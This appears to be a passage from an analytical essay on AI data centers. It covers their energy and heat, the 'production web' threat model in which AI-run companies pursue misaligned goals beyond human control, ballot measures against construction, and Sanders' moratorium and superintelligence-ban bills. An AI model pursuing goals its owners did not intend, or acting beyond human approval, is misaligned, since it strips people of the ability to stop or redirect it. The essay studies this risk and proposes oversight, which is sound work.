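| Competition punishes anyone who holds back | Partly true, though governments can bind all competitors at once |
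| The companies stop serving their owners and customers | Disputed |
| People can no longer stop them | Not true |

The loop is far from closed, because data centers still depend on people. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists shortages of gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, transmission lines, memory and chip packaging as limits on construction. People make or approve nearly all of these items. The industry also depends on human customers and on investors who expect a profit, and the IEA notes that its growth will be sensitive to their mood.

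The disputed assumption matters most. If each company's AI did what its shareholders wanted, it is hard to see why the AI would let them run out of air. A very rich company could also provide its shareholders with food and water for a small part of its income. On this view, the story requires AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, which makes it a case of ordinary misalignment spread across many companies. The text partly supports this reading, because its companies have learned to pursue a vague mixture of profit, size, market share and status by imitating human executives.

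A defender of the story can answer that the drift begins with people's decisions. A board that reviews every choice its AI makes is slower than a rival board that does not, so it tells the AI to stop asking for approval. Every board might wish the others would slow down, but any board that did so alone would fall behind. The AI would be following its instructions, yet the companies would end up doing things nobody would have approved. This seems plausible for many harms, as the history of pollution shows. It is less plausible for the destruction of everyone's drinking water, because people would notice and their AI systems could warn them well in advance.

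Clean electricity would not rule out this outcome, because a factory that runs on solar power can still cover farmland. Heat could also become a problem, since all the energy people use ends up as heat. If people used about 75 times as much energy as today, all from nuclear or fossil sources, that heat alone would warm the planet about as strongly as greenhouse gases do now. Data centers' energy use would have to double about 15 times to reach that level.

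Present electricity use is therefore weak evidence for or against the production web. The risk depends on whether people can still shut the industry down. Critch and Russell compare this to the fossil fuel industry, which people built and now find very hard to close or even regulate, partly because of the companies' political influence. They propose that companies report their computing use as they report their finances, and that a public body regularly assess whether humanity could still stop or redirect the automated economy. Electricity records would help with that assessment and with climate policy, since it is hard to hide how much power a large computing facility uses.

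### Halting construction

Voters approved 46 of 47 ballot measures restricting data center development in the November 2026 midterm elections, according to *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026). The article also cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed building AI data centers in their area.

Senator Bernie Sanders has tried to turn this opposition into national policy, and has combined it with a fear of superintelligence:

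| Proposal | Date | What it would do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National moratorium on data centers | December 2025 | Halt the construction of new AI data centers | A public appeal, followed by a bill |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act, with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | Earlier in 2026 | Put the moratorium into federal law | Not passed |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, with Representative Greg Casar | September 2026 | Ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced AI until new rules exist | Not passed |

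*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes the third proposal, which defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would write the safety rules, and developers would need federal approval before deploying advanced systems. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the proposal, including a safety researcher at OpenAI.

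Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 lapses, so Sanders would have to reintroduce both. Democrats will then control Congress, but President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight of AI and could veto either bill. In an early December speech to the Senate, Sanders called AI a "national emergency", said that the ballot results were an "unmistakable message", and moved from jobs, privacy and children's well-being to the possibility that AI could threaten humanity's existence.

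The ballot results do not show that voters share this last concern. A person can vote against a data center because of its size, noise, water use or effect on power bills, without believing in superintelligence. Giella cites a poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, but that was a separate question from the ones on the ballot.

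Some opponents of data centers reject the fear of extinction. Phillips describes people on the left who organize against data centers over water, energy and emissions, and who see talk of runaway AI as a distraction from these problems. They can march with people who fear superintelligence as long as both want construction to stop, but the two groups would probably disagree about when it should start again.

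Other campaigners want one law for both concerns. Resilience's *Beyond a moratorium* (2026) proposes a "Limits to AI Act" to limit the threats that AI poses "to humanity and the natural world". Resilience is a program of the Post Carbon Institute, an environmental nonprofit.

A construction halt has obvious weaknesses as a way to slow AI. It leaves existing data centers running, and they will soon do far more if the energy needed for a given task keeps falling tenfold a year. Companies can also build in other countries, which might have dirtier power. A halt would still have some effect, because companies want far more computing power than they have. The IEA thinks present bottlenecks already make the fastest growth in data centers less likely, and a national halt would be a much larger bottleneck. But someone would have to use the time gained to make AI safer or to agree on limits.

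Local bans are weaker because they mostly move construction to the next county or state. This helps the people who voted for them but hardly affects global emissions or the global supply of computing power.

### When the power is clean

A campaign that relies on environmental arguments may lose its case once companies solve the environmental problems. If a developer built a data center in a desert, powered it with its own solar panels and batteries, and cooled it with almost no water, the main complaints about emissions, water and power bills would no longer apply. Someone who fears superintelligence would have as much reason as before to object to the developer training a dangerous model there, but would have spent years telling the public that the problem was the power supply.

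The two concerns also apply to different buildings:

| Data center | Environmental case for a halt | Superintelligence case for a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Burns gas, trains the most advanced models | Strong | Strong |
| Burns gas, streams films | Strong | None |
| Runs on its own solar power, trains the most advanced models | Weak | Strong |
| Runs on its own solar power, streams films | Weak | None |

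In the United States, the environmental and catastrophic-risk cases overlap a good deal, because gas will probably supply most data centers' power in 2030. They overlap less in the European Union, where renewables are expected to supply 70 percent. A rule based on the environmental case would close the film service and approve the solar-powered training run.

The worry is easy to overstate in the near term. Clean electricity is scarce, and a data center that buys it from the grid may leave other customers relying on more gas power. Even with clean electricity, the chips and buildings would have an environmental footprint, and mining for them would continue. In many places, companies are turning to gas instead. Developers in the United States who can't get a grid connection quickly are planning gas-fired power stations on site, and the IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of these worldwide by 2030.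 The environmental case will probably remain strong for at least several more years, the period many people worried about superintelligence care about most.

Campaigners who mainly fear superintelligence take a risk by leading with data centers' water use or carbon emissions, because anyone can check those figures and opponents will use any exaggeration against the campaign's other claims. The risk for people who mainly care about the environment is that a bill banning superintelligence could pass without changing where any existing data center gets its power, and a politician could then tell them that Congress had dealt with AI.
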